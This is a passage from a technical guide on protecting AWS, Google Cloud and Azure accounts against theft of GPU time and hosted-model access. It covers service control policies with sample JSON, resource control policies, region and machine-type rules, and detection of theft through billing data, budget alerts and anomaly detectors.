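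Least-privilege access is also hard to apply to researchers because their needs change often. A team may fine-tune a model one week, test a new data service the next and need a different kind of GPU after that. If every change requires a new policy and a specialist's approval, researchers have to stop work and wait, which gives them a reason to ask for administrator rights and keep them.

An AWS permissions boundary sets the most that a principal can do. The principal can perform an action only if both its policy and its boundary allow it. A company can let researchers create their own roles on the condition that each new role carries the same boundary. A researcher who needs a role for a new data service can then make one in minutes. If the boundary excludes creating access keys and using unapproved models, the new role can do neither, however broad its policy is.

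This works best in an account used only for research, where broad rights over storage and experiments don't put customer services at risk. A company can also grant unusual permissions that expire automatically after a few hours. Either way, researchers must not be able to remove or edit the boundary. An intruder who becomes an administrator of the account can remove or edit it unless the company enforces its limits from outside the account.

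## Setting rules for every account: service control policies and their equivalents

On AWS, a company can use a service control policy (SCP) to enforce limits on an account from outside it. Staff in the organisation's management account write and attach SCPs, and administrators of member accounts normally cannot edit or remove them. Administrators can make mistakes and lose their credentials too, so the argument for narrow permissions also applies to them. If a company never needs GPU machines in its payroll account, it is safest to prevent even that account's administrator from starting one.

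SCPs also restrict a member account's root user. Many of the leaked keys that Truffle Security examined belonged to root users. SCPs are free, and AWS's *Select the region(s) where you want to operate and block the rest* recommends using them to limit the cost of cryptomining.

### One request through four levels

An SCP grants no permissions, so a request needs an "allow" at every level of the organisation and another in the principal's own policy. When a company turns SCPs on, AWS attaches one called FullAWSAccess to the root, every unit and every account. It allows everything, and most companies leave it in place and add "deny" rules. If someone removes it from a unit without replacing it, AWS refuses every action in every account below that unit.

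Suppose a company has two units. One holds its machine-learning accounts, and the other, called General, holds the rest and has an SCP that denies model calls. An administrator in each unit tries to call the same Claude model in Virginia:

| Level | Administrator of a web-shop account | Administrator of a machine-learning account |
|---|---|---|
| Root | FullAWSAccess allows the call | FullAWSAccess allows the call |
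| Unit | FullAWSAccess allows it, but the General unit's SCP denies it | FullAWSAccess allows the call |
| Account | FullAWSAccess allows the call | FullAWSAccess allows the call |
| Principal | The administrator's policy allows the call | The administrator's policy allows the call |
| Result | Refused | The model runs |

The web-shop administrator has four "allows" and one "deny", and the "deny" overrides the rest. The administrator can't fix this with a broader policy inside the account. In the machine-learning account, every SCP allows the call, but a program whose own policy didn't mention Bedrock would still fail at the last level.

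### Exemptions and limits

SCPs do not restrict the management account, so a thief with administrator rights there can call any model and remove the rules from every other account. Turning off SCPs for the organisation detaches all of them at once. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, turning them back on restores only FullAWSAccess, and the company has to reattach the others by hand. A thief could get this access from a leaked key, since the leaked keys that Truffle Security examined included working root keys for management accounts. A company should run no ordinary work in that account and keep as few credentials for it as possible.

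SCPs also do not apply to service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act on a customer's behalf. They do not apply to principals from outside the organisation either, even when one of its accounts has given them access to a resource.

In May, AWS (2026) raised the number of SCPs that a company can attach to the root, and to each unit and account, from five to ten. It also raised the maximum length of an SCP from 5,120 to 10,240 characters. An organisation can have up to 10,000 SCPs and five levels of units. AWS does not raise the limits on policies for individual customers.

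Since September 2025, SCPs have supported nearly everything that ordinary permission policies do, including "allow" statements with conditions or for particular resources (AWS, 2025). AWS's *SCP syntax* is out of date where it says that an "allow" must cover all resources. An SCP still cannot list the principals it applies to, so administrators have to use a condition to exempt a role.

### A policy for a company with one machine-learning unit

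The company in the example could protect itself with a policy in two parts. It attaches the first part to the root, so that it covers every member account:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ApprovedRegions",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "*",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringNotEquals": {
          "aws:RequestedRegion": ["us-west-2", "us-east-2", "us-east-1"]
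        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "NoLongLivedModelKeys",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "iam:CreateServiceSpecificCredential",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {
          "iam:ServiceSpecificCredentialServiceName": "bedrock.amazonaws.com"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "StayAndKeepLogs",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
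        "organizations:LeaveOrganization",
        "cloudtrail:StopLogging",
        "cloudtrail:DeleteTrail",
        "cloudtrail:UpdateTrail",
        "cloudtrail:PutEventSelectors"
      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

It attaches the second part to the General unit only:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "NoModelsOrTraining",
      "Effect": "Deny",
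      "Action": ["bedrock:*", "bedrock-mantle:*", "sagemaker:*"],
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "NoAcceleratorMachines",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": ["ec2:RunInstances", "ec2:StartInstances"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringLike": {
          "ec2:InstanceType": ["p*", "g*", "trn*", "inf*", "dl*"]
        }
      }
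    }
  ]
}
```

FullAWSAccess stays attached at every level, because neither part allows anything.

The region rule permits Virginia, Ohio and Oregon. With three regions open instead of six, the thief in the earlier GPU example could spend $240 an hour instead of $480.

The next rule stops anyone from creating a long-term Bedrock key, but existing keys still work. The company can block those too by denying the use of long-term keys, which became possible when AWS (2025) added a condition for the type of key. According to AWS's *Control permissions for generating and using Amazon Bedrock API keys*, the rule has to deny `CallWithBearerToken` for both of Bedrock's endpoints. One sample in AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Bedrock* denies it only for the older endpoint, so a company that copied the sample could leave the newer one open. Nobody can prevent the creation of short-term keys, but a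 similar rule can block their use.

The last rule in the first part stops accounts from leaving the organisation, because an account that left would no longer be subject to any SCP. The rule also stops anyone in a member account from switching off CloudTrail, the activity log, or narrowing what it records. This includes the company's own security staff, so they should run the main log from the management account.

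In the second part, the model rule has to name both `bedrock` and `bedrock-mantle`, because AWS gives the newer endpoint its own set of actions. For *Investigating the Cause of access_denied Errors with GPT-5.6 on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), the consultancy Classmethod tested a rule that denied both. It blocked all five routes to an OpenAI model that the engineer tried. All five worked before the test and again after the engineer removed the rule.

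The machine rule covers machine families that have GPUs or AI chips, whether the chips are made by AWS or other companies. It blocks starting these machines as well as launching them, because a thief could otherwise launch a cheap machine, stop it, change its type and start it again. AWS places each new account directly under the root, where the second part does not apply, so the company should promptly move new accounts into an organizational unit.

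The machine-learning unit needs its own rule, because the policy so far lets its accounts call any model. The company can deny every model except those on an approved list. This lowers the maximum burn rate for the whole unit, just as naming one model does for a single application. AWS's *Unlock new possibilities* explains that an approved list works better than a list of blocked models, because a blocklist leaves each new model available until someone adds it.

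As in a single application's policy, the approved list has to include any inference profile as well as the model. On the newer endpoint, the rule has to identify the model in a condition.

### What an administrator's credential can still do

Suppose a thief steals an administrator's credential for the web-shop account. The thief can't call Bedrock models or start GPU machines there, but can still start ordinary machines and mine a cryptocurrency that doesn't need GPUs. If the account has a quota of 1,000 virtual processors in each approved region, and each costs an assumed five cents an hour, the thief could spend:

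1,000 × 3 regions × $0.05 = $150 an hour, or $3,600 a day.

That is a serious theft, but the default quota for Claude Opus 4.7 would have allowed $216,000 a day in a single region.

If a role in a machine-learning account trusts the web-shop account, the thief can also take on that role. AWS then treats the thief as a principal of the machine-learning account, so the General unit's rules no longer apply. The thief might also find an OpenAI or Anthropic key stored in the web shop's systems. SCPs control requests to AWS, so they can't stop the thief from using that key.

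The policy also lets the thief create users and access keys, request higher quotas and close the account. A company whose staff all use temporary credentials can block everyone from creating users and access keys. It can also reserve quota increases for a central team and deny account closure. Each rule lengthens the policy and adds another exception for the company to manage.

In the machine-learning unit, a thief with administrator rights can do almost anything the researchers can, within the approved regions and models. SCPs work best in accounts that don't need expensive computing. The company still depends on quotas, caps and alerts to protect the accounts that do.

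### When a region rule blocks too much

Some AWS services are global and run from one region, usually Virginia. The sample policy approves Virginia, so it doesn't block most of them. A European company that approved only Frankfurt and Ireland would block its own access to IAM, which manages users and permissions, unless it exempted that service. The standard region rule in Control Tower, AWS's tool for managing organisations, exempts more than 80 services and actions.

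Region restrictions can also block hosted models, because AWS may send a request to a different region from the one the customer called. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the US inference profile uses Virginia, Ohio and Oregon. A company that blocks any one of them can't use the profile reliably, according to AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference*. Classmethod's *If you're using Bedrock in a Control Tower environment* describes a case in which someone called Sonnet 4.5 from SageMaker's development studio, AWS routed the request to Ohio, and an SCP blocked it. AWS can route requests even to regions that the account never turned on, so an administrator may not think to check them.

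Global inference profiles can send requests to supported regions anywhere in the world. AWS records the destination of these requests as "unspecified", so a policy that allows only approved regions blocks them unless "unspecified" is on the list. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* gives two solutions. A company can add "unspecified" to the list, which applies to every service, or it can exempt only requests that use an inference profile. The exemption is narrower, and the original call must still come from an approved region.

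The sample policy blocks global profiles, which cost about 10% less than regional ones. A company that spends $20,000 a month through the US profile therefore gives up about $2,000 a month in savings. Some companies would pay that to keep their data in the United States. The expense is harder to justify as protection against theft if the company can exempt the profiles it uses and set a quota for them.

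### Launch rules and the services they miss

Some companies go further and forbid staff from launching any machines directly. This rule can also block AWS managed services that start machines in the customer's account to run the customer's containers and functions. The AWS re:Post article *How do I allow EKS Auto Mode, ECS Managed Instances, and Lambda* describes the problem and suggests allowing a launch only when the machine uses a disk image that belongs to one of those services.

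This exception lets the services work, but it also lets a person launch a machine by hand from one of the same images. The rule doesn't limit the type of machine, so a thief could choose one with GPUs. It also needs upkeep, because the AWS accounts that own the images differ between regions and may change. The sample policy avoids most of these problems by denying only accelerator machines, so managed services can still launch ordinary ones.

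A rule about machine types can also block too little. The miners in the November 2025 campaign used groups of GPU machines that grew automatically, and also ran containers on Fargate, according to TechRadar's *AWS systems targeted by crypto mining scam using hijacked IAM credentials*. Fargate runs containers without the customer choosing a machine, so a rule about machine types does not cover it. The rule may also fail to stop the groups from growing, because AWS adds their machines through a service-linked role, which SCPs do not restrict. AWS does check the permissions of whoever sets up such a group, but a company should not rely on that check alone and should also keep accelerator quotas at zero in accounts outside the machine-learning unit.

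The operators of AMBERSQUID, the 2023 mining operation, also used services that companies tend to overlook. AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* is a useful checklist of such services. It lists the SCPs that AWS applies when a project nears its spend limit, which deny new resources in dozens of services, including ones for batch jobs, data processing, streamed desktops and building websites. However, while these SCPs stop a customer from creating a long-running container service, they don't block `ecs:RunTask`, the action that starts a container directly.

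A company can instead replace FullAWSAccess with a list of the services a unit uses. AWS then blocks every service not on the list, including any it launches later. But AWS generally recommends one broad "allow" with specific "denies", because a second, broader "allow" at the same level would override the list. An allow list makes most sense for a unit whose work seldom changes, such as payroll. Researchers would be blocked every time they tried a new service.

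### Exceptions that are too broad

When a region rule stops a model from working, the quickest fix is to exempt Bedrock from the rule. One solution on AWS re:Post is a sample that exempts every Bedrock action. This gets the application working again, but it also lets a thief use the account's token quota in every region, including those the company meant to close. An exemption for only the inference profile the application needs takes longer to write but leaves the rest of the rule in place.

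Exempt roles are another risk. Many companies exempt an emergency or deployment role in every account, often identifying it by name. If the exemption covers any role whose name begins with "Admin", a thief with administrator rights can create a role called "Admin2" and escape the rule. To prevent this, AWS keeps its own roles under a reserved path, and its ready-made SCPs deny everyone else the right to create or change roles there. A company should protect its own exempt roles in the same way.

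### Testing against past activity

A mistake in an SCP at the root can stop work in every member account at once. One AWS re:Post article recommends a rule that allows model calls only through labelled inference profiles, but warns that attaching it before teams have created their profiles will immediately block all their access to Bedrock.

The activity log can reveal many of these problems in advance. For the sample policy, the company would search CloudTrail for the past few months and look for:

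- any request in a region outside the three
- any model call or SageMaker activity in the General unit
- any launch of an accelerator machine there
- any creation of a long-term Bedrock key.

AWS also has a quicker report of which services each account last tried to use, but it doesn't list machine types, so it can't replace the log. Suppose the search finds 4,000 model calls from the marketing account. They may come from a chatbot that the security team didn't know about, which the company can move to the machine-learning unit before the rule starts. If nobody in marketing can explain the calls, they may be theft.

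The log can miss rare jobs, so the company still needs to introduce the policy in stages. It can first check the policy with Access Analyzer, which finds errors and can check whether a new version permits more than the old one. Then it can attach the policy to a test unit and move accounts in one at a time. AWS's *Service control policy examples* recommends starting with small units and gradually extending a rule to broader ones. The company should attach the policy to the root last.

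Since January 2026, AWS has been adding the identifier of the responsible policy to the errors it returns when a policy blocks a call, which makes them easier to trace. Classmethod found the identifier in the error messages on all five routes it tested. The status code alone did not identify the cause, because both 401 and 403 could mean, depending on the route, either that an SCP had blocked the call or that AWS had not yet released the model to the account. An engineer who sends the full message to the security team can save them from checking every SCP between the root and the account.

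### Resource control policies and ready-made rules

A resource control policy (RCP) limits who can use the organisation's resources, and it applies to principals both inside and outside the organisation. RCPs therefore fill one of the gaps in SCPs, which bind only the organisation's own principals. Like an SCP, an RCP grants no permissions. AWS's *RCP evaluation* describes a default RCP that allows every request and can't be detached, so a company uses RCPs by adding "deny" rules. AWS allows five RCPs per level, including the default, and each can have up to 5,120 characters.

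RCPs do little to stop a thief who is using the company's own credential, because AWS treats the thief as an insider. They are more useful against a thief who tries to keep access. An intruder with administrator rights could edit a role so that the intruder's own AWS account can take it on, then return after the company has cancelled every stolen key. The ready-made RCP for AWS projects blocks principals from other organisations from taking on such roles. It also blocks their access to stored files, container images and secrets, where they might find more keys. It should not affect the GitHub method described earlier, because a GitHub job is not an AWS principal when it requests a role. However, this means a thief could still get back in by editing the role to trust a GitHub repository that the thief controls.

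Projects also come with ready-made SCPs, so small companies do not have to write their own. These SCPs stop anyone in a project from leaving the organisation or closing the account. They also limit most services to the customer's chosen region, with exceptions for certain services in two US regions. However, they allow model calls in every region, so they do not reduce the number of token quotas a thief can use. They also do not forbid GPU machines or stop an administrator from switching off CloudTrail in the chosen region. Protection against theft therefore depends mostly on the project's spend limit.

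### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud's organisation policies and Azure Policy are similar to SCPs, but they mainly check the resource that someone is trying to create or change, while an SCP checks the request. They are therefore better suited to controlling rented machines, which someone has to create, than hosted models, which a thief can call without creating anything.

| Aim | AWS SCP | Google Cloud | Azure Policy |
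|---|---|---|---|
| Block GPU machines | Deny launches by machine type | Write a custom rule about machine types | Allow only approved machine sizes |
| Limit regions | Deny requests by region | Limit where new resources can go | Limit where new resources can go |
| Block model calls | Deny the call | Allow only listed models on Agent Platform, or deny the permission to call them | Block new model deployments, but not calls to existing ones |
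| Block long-lived keys | Deny their creation | Forbid new keys for service accounts | Require AI services to turn off access by key |
| Try a rule safely | Use a test unit and past logs | Use dry-run mode | Use audit mode |

Google also has deny policies, its closest match to an SCP. They can take a permission away from principals across the organisation, a folder or one project, and can name exceptions directly. The Gemini API is a separate service from Agent Platform, so a company that limits the models on Agent Platform still has to control Gemini API keys separately. Google's organisation rules cover only projects inside the organisation. In October 2026, attackers linked their own projects to victims' billing, and these rules would not have governed those projects.

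On Azure, Azure Policy rules that restrict new model deployments don't stop a thief from using an existing one with a stolen key. A company can prevent this with a rule that requires its AI services to refuse keys, so that programs have to log in with an identity and a temporary token. If the company assigns that rule to a management group above the subscription, a thief who becomes an Owner of the subscription still can't remove it.

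Google's dry-run mode and Azure's audit mode report what a rule would have blocked while letting the work continue. A company can leave a rule in that mode for a month and fix any problems that appear before enforcing the rule. At all three providers, enforcing a rule does not shut down machines a thief has already started, so the company still has to find those itself.

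## Detecting theft in billing data

Organisation-wide rules still leave some accounts where an intruder can start expensive machines or call expensive models, because researchers need to do the same there. The third view is that a company should watch these accounts closely and react quickly. Billing data is a good place to start because it records nearly all chargeable use, including use of services that nobody thought to monitor. A security team that watched only for new machines could have missed much of the AMBERSQUID mining operation, but every service the miners used added to the victim's bill.

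Billing data can also reveal some thefts that other controls miss, such as the October 2026 case in which attackers linked their own projects to victims' billing accounts. Google Cloud's *View and manage cost anomalies* describes a dashboard that covers every project linked to a billing account, which should have included the attackers' projects.

The main weakness of cloud billing data is that it arrives late. It also misses some activity. Checking whether a stolen key works is usually free, so it leaves no billing record. Calls made with a stolen OpenAI key appear on the owner's OpenAI bill, not the cloud provider's.

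### From meter to billing record

Suppose a thief starts a machine with eight GPUs at 14:20 and stops it at 16:50. At the assumed $40 an hour, the machine costs $100 for 20 GPU-hours. The charge reaches the owner in four steps:

1. The machine-rental service measures how long the machine ran.
2. It reports that usage to the provider's billing system, at intervals that differ from one service to another.
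3. The billing system applies the customer's price, discounts and credits.
4. The provider writes billing records and copies them to the customer's dashboards, alerts and exports. An export is a regular delivery of the full records to storage that the customer's own software can read.

Google Cloud divides usage into hourly windows, so this theft would appear as $26.67 for the hour starting at 14:00, $40 for the hour starting at 15:00 and $33.33 for the hour starting at 16:00.

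A model call follows the same path, but the meter counts tokens. In August 2026 AWS cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to FinOps Weekly's *AWS Updates 2026-08-27* (2026). At those prices, a call with 100,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs:

0.1 × $4 + 0.002 × $20 = $0.44

AWS billing data has one line for each combination of product, usage type and operation, totaled by the hour, day or month, so the account owner will not find a record of a single call. A thousand calls in an hour, each with 100,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, could appear as two lines, one for 100 million input tokens costing $400 and one for two million output tokens costing $40.

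These are the most useful fields for finding theft, based mainly on Google Cloud's *Structure of Detailed data export*:

| Field | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Service and SKU (the code for one priced item) | A model or machine type that the company doesn't use |
| Start and end of the hourly window | Heavy use at an unusual time |
| Project and its place in the organisation | Charges from a project nobody recognises |
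| Region | Use in a region where the company has no work |
| Amount and unit of usage | More GPU-hours or tokens, even if the cost has not changed |
| Cost, cost at list price and credits | Use that a discount or credit conceals |
| Labels and tags | Machines with no known owner |
| Type of seller | Charges from another company's product |

Google's detailed export can also identify individual rented machines. It offers this level of detail for about 20 services, not including the Gemini API or Agent Platform.

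A company should turn on the export before it needs the data. Google Cloud's *Understand the Cloud Billing data tables in BigQuery* explains that a new export goes back at most to the start of the previous month, and only if the customer stores it in one of two multi-region locations. An intruder with enough access could delete records from the export, and Google cannot restore them. A newer export, which Google previewed in June 2026, goes to a dataset that customers cannot alter. It uses FOCUS, a common billing data format that also helps companies that use several providers.

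### How late the data arrives

AWS's cost data can lag usage by up to 24 hours, and AWS refreshes its main export at least once a day. Azure's data typically arrives within 8 to 24 hours, according to Microsoft's *Understand Cost Management data*, and Microsoft updates its estimates for the current month six times a day. Google does not guarantee when its export will arrive. A forum answer in *Are there any APIs to get billing costs?* quotes Google's documentation as saying costs are typically available within a day but sometimes take longer.

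Early billing figures can also change. AWS may revise a month's export for two weeks after the month ends, and Azure can take three days to close a billing period. A detector that checks each day only once may miss a theft whose charges arrive late, so it should recheck recent days whenever new data comes in.

Billing data can arrive days late. Anodot (2024), which monitors cloud costs, published AWS's explanation of a delay to its cost data that lasted nearly four days in March 2024. Terra's *Google delays in Billing data export to BigQuery* (2026) records that Google reported delays to its billing export in January 2026 and advised customers to use its billing website in the meantime. Software that reads only the export would find nothing unusual during such a delay, because it would have no new records to check. A company that relies on the export should also set an alert for when no new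 records have arrived for a day.

### Budget alerts

The simplest alert is a message the provider sends when recorded spending passes a fixed threshold chosen by the customer. AWS usually updates budget data every 8 to 12 hours, so spending may pass the threshold before the message arrives.

Suppose a company spends about $4,000 a day on GPUs, or $120,000 in a 30-day month, and sets a monthly alert at $130,000. If a thief adds $2,000 a day from the first of the month, spending passes the threshold on day 22, after $44,000 of theft. With a daily budget of $5,000, the first full day of theft would exceed the limit.

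AWS sends each alert about actual spending only once per budget period. If an expensive but legitimate training run triggers the monthly alert on the 10th, a theft on the 12th won't trigger it again. Setting several thresholds, such as $130,000, $150,000 and $200,000, reduces this problem. AWS can also send alerts when it forecasts that spending will exceed the budget, but it needs about five weeks of usage data to make the forecast.

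Fixed alerts on actual spending don't require a spending history, so they suit accounts that should never use a service. An account with no reason to call models could have a $1 budget for Bedrock and another for AWS Marketplace, which bills for some third-party models. Any real theft of model access would push spending past $1 almost immediately, but the alert would not be sent until the billing data arrived.

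An alert can also trigger an automatic shutdown. But AWS warns that an auto-scaling group, like those in the November 2025 mining campaign, will replace the stopped machines unless the owner also removes the group's permission to launch more.

### The providers' anomaly detectors

A fixed threshold suits steady spending. Anomaly detectors estimate each day's expected cost from past use, so they can allow for quiet weekends or a busy end of the month. AWS, Google Cloud and Azure each offer a detector, but the three detectors measure different things.

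| Detector | What it compares with past use | Usual time from use to detection |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Cost after discounts, by service, account, tag or cost category | Up to 24 hours |
| Google Cloud, standard | Each project's cost, before promotional credits | Next day |
| Google Cloud, early anomalies | Estimated daily cost of one AI service in a project | 20 to 40 minutes |
| Azure | Total usage in a subscription | 36 to 60 hours |

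AWS's detector ran once a day until AWS (2024) increased that to as many as three times. A run partway through the day could miss a spike because the day's total was incomplete. In the earlier example, a $6,000 day would have cost only about $3,000 by noon, less than the $4,000 of a normal full day. AWS (2025) now compares the latest 24 hours with equivalent periods on earlier days, so the detector no longer has to wait for the day to end.

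The detector also needs at least 10 days of history. If a thief switches on Bedrock in an account that has never used it, a monitor that tracks each service separately will find no anomaly in Bedrock until it has 10 days of spending data, and by then the baseline includes the theft. This gap is serious because Mandiant found several victims who had never used hosted models.

A monitor that tracks the whole account should help, because the account's total already has a history and the new charges would raise it. However, AWS warns that a fall in spending on one service can hide a rise in another when a monitor tracks only the total. A company should therefore monitor both the account total and individual services. AWS (2025) made this easier by letting one monitor track every member account separately and add new accounts automatically.

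AWS sets up its detector automatically for many new customers. By default, it sends an alert only when the cost is more than 40% above the expected amount and the excess is at least $100. The company that spends $4,000 a day would get no alert until its daily cost passed $5,600. Alerts go out in a daily summary to the email address of the account's root user. At many companies that mailbox may go unread at weekends, so the owner should have immediate alerts sent to the people who can respond.

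Azure's detector is the slowest of the three. Microsoft's *Identify anomalies and unexpected changes in cost* says the detector uses 60 days of history and a neural network called WaveNet to forecast each day's total usage. It runs 36 hours after the day ends, to make sure the data is complete. The delay between a theft and the check is therefore about 36 to 60 hours, depending on the time of day the theft occurs.

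Azure checks one total for the whole subscription, so a theft that would stand out in a small project may go unnoticed in a large one. Microsoft reports each anomaly by email only once, and only to people for whom someone has set up an alert. It also checks that the alert's creator still has access, so the emails can stop without anyone noticing if that person leaves the company.

### What early anomalies changed

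In July 2026 Google Cloud launched early anomalies, a detector for unusual spending on hosted models. It sends an alert 20 to 40 minutes after use, while Google's standard detector reports unusual spending the next day. Like Google's spending caps, it works from estimated costs. According to Nambi, it builds a seasonal baseline for each service in a project without any setup, and lists the three SKUs that contribute most to a rise in spending.

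This is a large improvement for detecting LLMjacking, but detecting the theft of rented GPU time still depends on the next-day detector. The early detector checks each service's total cost for the day, so a slow theft may take several hours to trigger it. Google sets the threshold, and customers can't lower it.

Customers can also lose the benefit of early warnings by choosing Google's daily summary, which includes early anomalies, over one email per anomaly. A company that chose the summary to reduce clutter could receive a 30-minute warning many hours late. It can instead send the alerts to a program that contacts whoever is on duty.

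AWS's and Azure's built-in anomaly detectors aren't as fast, but a company can count its running machines without waiting for billing data. DoiT, which sells tools for managing cloud costs, checks live usage every 30 minutes and says it reports anomalies found this way within an hour of use. A company could write a simpler check for GPUs that lists the running machines and adds up their prices. Unlike billing data, such a check covers only the services its author thought to include.

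### A detector worked by hand

Companies can also build their own detector from exported billing records. Suppose GPU costs over seven days were:

$3,500, $3,750, $3,900, $4,000, $4,100, $4,250 and $4,600.

The median, or middle value, is $4,000. The distances from the median, in order of size, are $0, $100, $100, $250, $250, $500 and $600. Their middle value is $250, which is called the median absolute deviation. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much values vary:

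1.4826 × $250 ≈ $371

This example uses seven days to keep it short, but a real detector should use several weeks. Each new day's score is its cost minus the median, divided by $371. The company investigates any day that scores above 3, which means a cost of more than about $5,112.

| Day's cost | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $4,300 | 0.8 | No alert |
| $4,900, including $900 of theft | 2.4 | No alert |
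| $6,000, including $2,000 of theft | 5.4 | Alert |

The median matters because it is robust, meaning that one extreme day barely changes it. Suppose the past 30 days include one training run that cost $40,000. The median would stay close to $4,000, but the mean would rise to $5,200 and the standard deviation to about $6,500. A threshold three standard deviations above the mean would then be nearly $25,000, so a thief could use $20,000 of compute in a day without triggering an alert.

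A detector based only on cost still misses the $900 theft. The company can add a first-use rule, which sends an alert when a machine type or model appears in a region where the account has not used it in the past 90 days. If the company trains only in Oregon and the thief starts the same type of machine in Ohio, the first billing record from Ohio triggers the alert, however small the charge. The thief in the September 2025 case moved to another region, so this rule could have caught that theft.

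The first-use rule won't help if the thief uses the same machines in the same region as the researchers. It also produces false alarms whenever someone tries a new model. Researchers can avoid most of these by adding the model to a shared list before they use it.

### Eleven false alarms a day

Watching one daily total is easy, but a large company has many. With 200 cloud accounts and 40 combinations of service and region in each, it has 8,000 daily series to check. If ordinary costs followed the bell-shaped normal distribution, 0.135% of honest days would score above 3:

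8,000 × 0.00135 ≈ 11 false alarms a day

That is about 3,900 false alarms a year. If checking each one takes 15 minutes, the team spends almost three hours a day on them. A company that suffers one theft a year would have to find it among these thousands of false alarms, and people who have dismissed hundreds of alerts may well dismiss the real one. Real costs are also less regular than a normal distribution because training runs start and stop suddenly, so the number of false alarms could be much higher.

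Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 would reduce the false alarms to about one every four days. But on a typical day a thief could then steal about $1,480 of compute without triggering an alert, up from $1,110.

A minimum sum works better for most companies. Suppose 7,500 of the 8,000 series normally cost less than $20 a day. If the company ignores rises of less than $500, ordinary variation in those series should almost never trigger an alert. The other 500 would produce about five false alarms a week. A thief who spent $2,000 in one of the small series would still exceed both the minimum and the threshold.

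The company could also wait for two high days in a row before sending an alert. If each day's costs were independent of the last, this would cut false alarms to about one every ten weeks. But a three-day training run makes all three days expensive, so the real improvement would be smaller. Waiting would also give a thief an extra day.

Heaton recommends sending alerts that need attention to more than one person, through a channel that works outside office hours, and stating in advance who may act on them. Otherwise the person who reads an alert at 3 a.m. may be afraid to stop what could be an important training run.

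### How accurate are the providers' detectors?

AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft explain how their detectors work, but their documentation doesn't give the share of thefts the detectors catch or the share of alerts that are false. A detector's use of machine learning is therefore not a reason to trust it more than a simple threshold. Even if the companies published these rates, they might not apply to a customer whose costs are unusually steady or irregular.

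A company can test its theft detector on old billing records. It could take 90 days of records from a period when it believes there was no theft, add $900 to each day in turn, and count how many additions trigger an alert, then repeat the test with $2,000 and $10,000. Running the detector on the unchanged records gives the number of false alarms. These tests show which thefts the company would miss, but not how long a real alert would take.

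Measuring the delay requires a live test, such as running a GPU machine in a region the company doesn't use and timing the alert. With AWS's default settings, a $40 test would never trigger an alert because of the $100 minimum, so the tester would have to spend more or lower the thresholds first.

### Theft that doesn't raise the bill

A detector that tracks only cost can miss large thefts. Suppose a start-up has $100,000 in promotional credits and uses none of them itself. A thief could use $2,000 a day for 50 days before the start-up owed anything. If the start-up watches only the amount it owes, it may not notice the theft until then. Google's detector avoids this problem by leaving promotional credits out of its calculation. Microsoft bases Azure's detector on usage before prices are applied.

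Theft of prepaid capacity can also leave the bill unchanged. A company that has paid for 100 GPU-hours a day and uses 60 will pay the same if a thief uses the other 40. The immediate loss is small, but the company's own jobs may have to wait, and the thief may also have access to resources that are not prepaid.

Price cuts can also conceal theft. Suppose a company used 800 million GPT-5.6 Sol input tokens a day before the August price cut. At $5 per million, that cost $4,000 a day. The same use now costs $3,200, so a thief could add 200 million tokens a day and the bill would return to $4,000. A detector that compares only costs would miss the theft.

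Companies can solve this problem by tracking usage as well as cost. In these examples, GPU-hours rise from 60 to 100 and tokens from 800 million to a billion, whatever the customer pays. AWS lets customers set budgets for both usage and cost. A company can't sensibly add GPU-hours, input tokens and output tokens together, so it needs a separate series for each, and every extra series brings more false alarms.

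Until August 2026, AWS's detector also missed some other companies' models, because AWS bills for them through AWS Marketplace and did not include Marketplace charges in its anomaly detection. A company could turn on the detector for every service and still get no warning about stolen use of Claude, one of the models thieves want most. AWS (2026) added third-party models on Bedrock to the detector, and customers don't have to change any settings. The announcement covers only Bedrock models, so a separate budget for Marketplace charges is still a sensible precaution.

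### Slow theft and honest growth

A thief can stay below a daily threshold for weeks. At $900 a day, the theft in the worked example would cost the company $27,000 in a month without triggering the cost rule on an average day. It would also raise the detector's baseline. If the detector uses the median of the past 30 days, then after 16 days of theft more than half of those days include stolen use, and the median moves towards $4,900.

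A cumulative sum can catch this kind of theft. Each day, the company takes the amount spent above $4,000, subtracts an allowance of $185 for ordinary variation, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. It sends an alert when the total passes $1,855, or five times the $371 standard deviation. A theft of $900 a day adds $715, so on otherwise average days the total would be:

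$715 after one day, $1,430 after two and $2,145 after three.

The alert comes on the third day, after $2,700 of theft. The company should calculate the $4,000 baseline from a period it has checked and not let the detector update it automatically. If ordinary costs are independent from day to day and normally distributed, one series would produce a false alarm about every two and a half years. All 8,000 series would produce eight or nine false alarms a day, so the method is best kept for the few that cost the most.

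The length of a theft is a poor guide to whether a detector could have found it on the first day. METR lost about $600,000 in three weeks, or roughly $28,600 a day, which would score 77 in the worked example. METR's normal spending may have been far higher and less regular than the example's, which would have lowered its score.

Legitimate growth can look the same as slow theft. If a company's application becomes popular, its model costs rise every week and the cumulative sum soon triggers an alert. Dividing the cost by a measure of business activity, such as the number of customers, helps to tell the two apart. Suppose the application costs $4,000 a day for 10,000 customers, or 40 cents each. If it grows to 12,250 customers and costs $4,900 a day, the cost per customer is still 40 cents. If the daily cost reaches $4,900 with only 10,000 customers, the cost per customer has risen to 49 cents,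 and the increase should be investigated.

Research has no such measure, but teams can record planned training runs with their dates, accounts and machine types. An analyst can then check an alert against this record in a minute or two. Google also lets customers mark an anomaly as expected, which helps its standard detector adapt. Customers should do this only after someone has confirmed the reason for the anomaly, or the detector may start to treat theft as normal.

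### Missing tags and shared keys

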